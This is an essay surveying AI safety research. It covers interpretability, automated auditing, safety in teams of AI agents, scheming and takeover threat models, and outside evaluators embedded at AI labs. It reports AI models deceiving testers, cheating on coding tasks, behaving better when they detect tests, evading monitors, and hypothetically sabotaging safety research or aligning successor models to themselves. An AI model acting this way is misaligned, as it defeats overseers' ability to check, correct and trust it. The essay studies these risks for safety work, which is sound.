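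One reader replied that a full explanation is unattainable because AI systems contain far more detail than any person could hold in mind, but still thought that much of the ambitious work was more likely to apply to very different systems. Another argued that if developers train a model until a monitor stops flagging problems, they may train it to evade the monitor. This reader added that someone who understood the cause of the problem could correct the cause instead.

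New evidence also suggests that networks are less tangled than researchers had feared. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of one language model that about 90% of neuron responses have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained, though he calls his view a working hypothesis. In 2023, a project he had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the tools and definitions have changed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) agree in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that people can describe neurons concisely, but Cammarata co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent support.

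If the hypothesis is right, Nanda's team may have given up on full explanation too early. But a list of what each neuron does does not yet explain how the model decides, and in a model with a million neurons, 2–4% is still 20,000 to 40,000. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

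### A goal, a means or insurance?

The final goal of alignment research is well-behaved AI systems, not understanding. People may also be curious about how artificial minds work, but research can satisfy that curiosity without making any system safer.

Understanding has already been useful as a means, often in small amounts. Lindsey's team did not need a full theory of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discover that its test results were misleading. Understanding can also correct a measure of success. Shone and Dunlap studied methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Judged by test scores alone, the methods worked, because the models scored lower on tests of that knowledge, but most of the methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

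Gao's second argument is that alignment researchers may need theory to anticipate how systems unlike any they have tested will behave, just as engineers needed some theory to foresee that propellers would behave differently near the speed of sound. Such theory helps only if it applies to those systems. Google DeepMind thinks that most discoveries about current models are not directly useful for later ones and mainly show which methods of investigation work. A principle that holds across many designs could therefore be much more useful for this purpose than an explanation of one model's quirks.

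Researchers can partly test whether understanding protects against unexpected failures by making predictions. A team that claims to understand why a training method works could predict where it will fail in the next generation of models, before anyone has tested them. Another team could make predictions from past test results alone. If the first team does no better, even where the new models differ most from the old, its understanding has not proved to be much protection. Ngo regards powerful, novel predictions as the objective measure of science, and Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction as a suitable task. Marks should also welcome a contest with a clear result.

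Such a contest would not require anyone to decide in advance which discoveries to make. But it would be unfair to research that is still years from making predictions, and it couldn't include AI systems that nobody has built. People who fund that research have to rely partly on judgement, which is a good reason to support several approaches.

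## What does the record of AI safety research show?

AI safety researchers have reduced several kinds of misbehaviour in current models. They disagree about how much this will help with far more capable models, partly because they judge progress by different standards. The table shows how the record looks by five of these standards.

| Standard | Evidence of progress | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reduced in current models | Newer models misbehave much less in automated audits | Agents still act outside their instructions in real use |
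| Design rules gained | A remedy that makes teams of agents act more safely | Researchers have tested it only on Claude models |
| Transfer to new settings | Some training helps in unfamiliar situations | A model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a team |
| Protection relative to capability | Models can help to monitor other models | Capability is growing faster than before, and protection has no comparable measure |
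| Distance from the final goal | Researchers can correct models whose work they can check | They have made little progress on work that is hard to check |

### Better behaviour in current models

By early 2025, companies were using reinforcement learning heavily. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Some of the results were worrying. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in tests, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on programming tasks. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* that he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it.

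Leike later decided that the memo had aged badly. Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment is automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to lead a model into misbehaving and another model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Leike was most struck by how well simple changes to training worked.

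The newer models may seem better behaved only because they have learned to recognise tests. This was part of the explanation for Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more when Lindsey's team weakened its awareness of being tested. Opus 4.5 is stronger evidence of real improvement. Anthropic removed a set of training data that it found was making the model suspicious of tests, and the final model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. If its good behaviour had come mainly from spotting tests, it should have looked worse after this change. Leike makes no such claim for other companies' models.

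Models still misbehave in use despite the improvement. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian-language *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*, notes that new cases of agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. People now run many more agents and journalists are looking for such stories, so these cases don't show that models have become worse.

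### A rule for teams of agents

Practical fields also progress by finding rules that designers can follow. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that would make a team of AI agents act as safely as a single agent running the same model.

In one of their tasks, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that made no unnecessary treatments would have had to treat 27, at an average cost of

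(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. The researchers compared a single agent's choices with those of a team of one manager and eight programmers.

The teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about 5 points for two less capable models.

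Srinivasan and colleagues thought the main cause was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and those that noticed a danger were less likely to fix it. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers used a regression covering all the models. A single agent scored 0.241 higher than a team on a scale from 0 to 1. When they allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 0.039. These behaviours therefore accounted for

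(0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 ≈ 84%

of the gap.

This figure may be too high. The researchers used an AI model to find the behaviours in the agents' transcripts, and they told it beforehand how well each program had done. They instructed it not to reason backwards from the result, but that is hard for people and may be hard for an AI model too.

The tests of possible remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the teams' instructions themselves and typically ran each version about 30 times per model. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. Teams with this arrangement did about as well as single agents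 on the sepsis task, whichever model they used.

The remedy also worked fairly well when the agents recommended news articles and had to avoid spreading misinformation, although the team running Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below the single agent. When the task was to write proposals for consulting clients, an independent ethics lead made teams running Claude Opus 4.1 more ethical than a single agent. This is good evidence for the technical norm that people who want a team of agents to be as careful as one agent should write down the safety requirements and give one of the agents the authority to enforce them. Anyone who runs agents can follow this norm without retraining a model.

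The norm has limits, since all the models came from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, and none of the agents was trying to undermine the others. Because the goals conflicted, "safer" partly meant "more expensive". Srinivasan and colleagues took the single agent's choice as their target because it shows what a fully informed, aligned decision-maker would do. A hospital that weighed money against missed cases differently might choose another target.

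The same experiments give little reason to expect good behaviour to transfer from one setting to another. Models behaved worse in teams than alone, as they did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. The size of the gap on one task also didn't predict its size on another. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news task. Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to give ethical advice improved its behaviour in a quite different audit, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

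### Is protection keeping up with capability?

Models can become safer per task while the total danger grows, if people use them for more tasks or more dangerous ones. So it matters how fast capability is growing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

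Nobody has a similar index for protection. In early 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, drew four "fake graphs" from intuition in *State of AI safety* (Barak, 2026). He thought capabilities were still improving exponentially and alignment was improving too, though perhaps not fast enough for the higher stakes. He had seen little scheming, by which he meant a model covertly pursuing long-term goals of its own, so he thought developers could use models to monitor other models. But he thought defences against attackers were still weak and society was not ready for AI.

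Separating these trends was useful because people easily mistake good news about one for good news about all of them. However, readers disagreed with the graphs. One asked what the vertical scale for alignment was. Barak replied that he had been deliberately vague, but that a logarithmic scale might make sense, since the chance of error should fall by some factor *C* with each tenfold rise in capability. Suppose *C* is 4, but researchers only manage to halve the error rate each time. After three tenfold rises, errors are 8 times rarer than at the start, but they needed to be 64 times rarer. The graph would show steady improvement even though the models made eight times as many errors as they safely could.

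Another reader thought a flat line for scheming might be misleading. On this reader's suggestion, the frequency of scheming is roughly

resists correction × has misaligned goals × evades safeguards × understands its own situation,

where each term is a probability. Suppose the first three rise from 0.1 to 0.9 while the last stays at 0.0001. Scheming remains extremely rare, at about 7 cases in 100,000. If the last term then rises to 0.5, the frequency jumps to 36%. Barak wasn't sure he accepted this way of dividing up the problem. But the example is a good reason to measure the parts separately and not wait for scheming itself to become common.

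AI is speeding up safety research as well. Leike reports that Claude writes almost all of his team's research code and does most of the transcript reading. Around November 2025, managers in alignment research said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they were right, 75 to 90 people with the tools could do the work of 100 without them, which means the tools let each person do 11–33% more. The benefit is probably larger now, but the people who make models more capable have the same tools, and there is no good evidence that protection is keeping pace with capabilities.

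### How far away is the goal?

Like Niiniluoto's traveller, a safety researcher can measure either how far the field has come or how far it has left to go. Leike is encouraged by the progress made in 2025, but says that alignment is still in "easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. People will not always be able to check the work of a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any person.

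His team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", whose results are difficult to judge, and made little progress. Part of the difficulty is measurement. To test whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, researchers often calculate the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (result with weak supervision − supervisor's own result) / (best possible result − supervisor's own result).

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and the model reaches 80% but could reach 90% with perfect supervision, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 20/30, or two thirds. Someone has to know the right answers to calculate this, and perhaps nobody does for the tasks that matter most.

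Leike proposes that people build a trustworthy AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and have it help align its successors, rather than try to align a superintelligence directly. He expects people to be able to check its work because alignment research is their own field. A reader of his post objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Similarly, an attack that works on one copy of a program usually works on the others. Leike suggests having models repeat the most interesting results many times, but that gives little protection against an error they all share. Barak doesn't think current alignment is good enough to hand the problem over to AI, and he expects people to need many more rounds of experiments.

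Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, accepts most of Leike's evidence but is more worried. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) explains why using Chris Olah's scale of how difficult safety might turn out to be. The scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on Apollo and very few have worked on P versus NP, so the scale doesn't simply measure effort. For problems harder than Apollo, more money and staff may not be enough without a new idea.

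Hubinger thinks that if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, the problem is no harder than building the steam engine was, and they will probably succeed. But he sees little evidence that the problem is easier than the Apollo program was. In early 2024 he had listed three ways training might produce a dangerously misaligned model and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

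| Possible cause | Hubinger's estimate in early 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training to predict text | 5–10% | Now 1–5%, because larger models have not shown the problem |
| Later training that brings out a harmful character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, that reward gaining power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly tested |

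The record has therefore reassured Hubinger most about the danger he had considered least likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares judge the field much more harshly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare it to alchemy. Engineers who build nuclear reactors understand the physics and can say in detail what might go wrong, and some reactors have still failed. AI developers, they argue, grow models that they do not understand, and their plans for controlling a superintelligence are little more than hopes. This fairly describes how immature the theory is by the standards of established engineering. But a field can do useful work before it has a mature theory. Durand and Lesley could do so with propellers because failed tests in a wind tunnel did not kill anyone.

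The difference between these verdicts is hard to settle by looking at how current models behave, because the same conversation with Claude could leave both views unchanged. Hubinger wrote that if he had to choose between the values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average person, and each were worked out under ideal conditions, he would probably choose Claude's. Yudkowsky commented that the model had come "not more than one millionth" of the way to matching the person. He thinks the model is playing a character, and that whatever it actually wants would lead to an inhuman outcome if it had more power.

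### Can later systems fail more than once?

Much of the disagreement is about whether people can learn to control powerful AI by correcting failures, as engineers learned from the Comet crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can't, because developers can experiment freely only on AI that is too weak to take over, and the methods they develop must work at the first attempt on AI that could. They compare this to launching a space probe. Designers can test the probe's parts on the ground, but conditions in space always differ somewhat, and nobody can bring the probe back for repairs.

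One of Hubinger's readers argued instead that alignment has turned out to be easier than expected because people can fail many times and still recover. In the reader's view, no new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage suddenly, because training is expensive and progress has been smooth. Each aligned model can also help people supervise the next, which will be only slightly smarter. The reader cited an experiment in which people with little expertise, helped by AI, successfully supervised a stronger misaligned model.

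Hubinger agreed that one new model probably couldn't take over by itself. He was more worried about models sabotaging safety research. Companies will probably use each model to help design its successor. A misaligned model could then align its successor with itself instead of with people, and leave any takeover to a later, more capable generation. Nobody would see a dramatic failure to learn from, and companies might give such models more and more responsibility in the meantime.

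The reader compared the chain of models to mathematical induction, in which each step follows with certainty from the one before. Each handover between models, however, has some chance of failing. If that chance is 1%, the chance of at least one failure over 20 handovers is about 18%, and if it is 10%, about 88%. These figures assume that nobody corrects a failure between generations. The chain is much safer if people usually notice and correct failures, but Hubinger's concern is that a misaligned model would try to prevent them from doing so.

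He also expects supervision to become harder because progress is exponential. If each model is twice as capable as the last, the gap between successive models doubles each time, but the ratio stays at 2. Nobody knows whether the difficulty of supervision depends on the gap or the ratio.

The two views predict much the same thing about current models. Both expect companies to find visible faults and reduce them. Suppose someone starts by thinking the views equally likely, and gives the improvements of 2025 a 90% chance of happening if alignment stays manageable and an 80% chance if the hard part lies ahead. After seeing the improvements, the probability of the optimistic view should rise only to

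0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

Some older predictions were more informative. The reader pointed out that many people had expected advanced AI to pursue a single goal ruthlessly, and that current models behave much more like people. This should reduce confidence in the theory behind that expectation. It doesn't refute Hubinger, who never expected the initial training to produce such a system and attributes the risk to a kind of training that companies have hardly begun.

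Future evidence could distinguish the views better. If the optimists are right, each generation of models should remain about as good as the last at catching faults planted in its successor, whereas the catch rate should fall if Hubinger is right. He also expects training on long tasks to make models seek power and hide it, and suggests checking this on test models. Researchers call these "model organisms", after the easily studied species that biologists use, such as fruit flies (Transformer, *No, alignment isn’t solved*). If such training repeatedly failed to produce power-seeking, even in models good at hiding things, that would count against his view. Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that the test models were too weak, so their view is harder to test in advance. It may still be true, but the argument for it has to rest on theory.

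People also have some control over how many attempts they get. Even the steam engine, near the easy end of Olah's scale, became safe only after many boilers had exploded, but each explosion was local and people could inspect the wreckage. A company has more chances to notice a failure if it keeps people in charge of designing new models and keeps older models as independent checks. Handing the work over quickly reduces those chances, so the one-chance argument is strongest when companies are in a hurry.

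### Who should judge?

The people with the best evidence about AI safety mostly work for the companies that build the models. Leike, Hubinger and Barak have all been frank about problems, but they see evidence that others can't check, and researchers often overrate their own progress. For example, Yudkowsky reminded Hubinger of BACON, an early program that searched data for numerical patterns. Its makers thought it was a large step towards automated science. Outsiders such as Yudkowsky, who has argued publicly for many years that alignment is extremely hard, have biases too.

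Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, a breach OpenAI described in an August report, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but they also decided which non-public information it could disclose.

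In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research and Transluce have published many of their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

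| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training records and test results | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
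| Other limits on publication | The company has no veto | Staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What evaluators may say about removals | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they affected the conclusions |

Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

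Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access. Transluce says it does not have this. The ban on publishing results about internal models is particularly serious because a model that helps design its successor may never be released.

METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic shows the value of letting an outsider read a company's private reports. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Without an outsider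 who could read both versions, the public would not have known how close the figure was to two.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study and took no payment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the missing material, Anthropic refused to supply it. In her reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

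Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR also discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges concludes that METR isn't a meaningful check at all, which goes too far, since METR can publish findings that embarrass the company. But METR can only report what it finds, without the legal authority that bank examiners have.

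Besides access, evaluators need methods that others can use. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face asks for expertise and repeatable tests. If two evaluators can run the same test and get the same answer, readers have less need to trust either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore them when making decisions. Evaluators are well placed to judge how models behave and whether a company's safeguards work, but neither they nor the companies that invite them in have any special right to decide for everyone else whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

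Apollo's work at OpenAI could provide some evidence on Hubinger's main worry. It will examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If Apollo finds attempts that OpenAI's monitors missed, the case that developers get many safe tries will be much weaker. If it finds none, that will be reassuring only to the extent that Apollo has evidence the monitors would have caught them.
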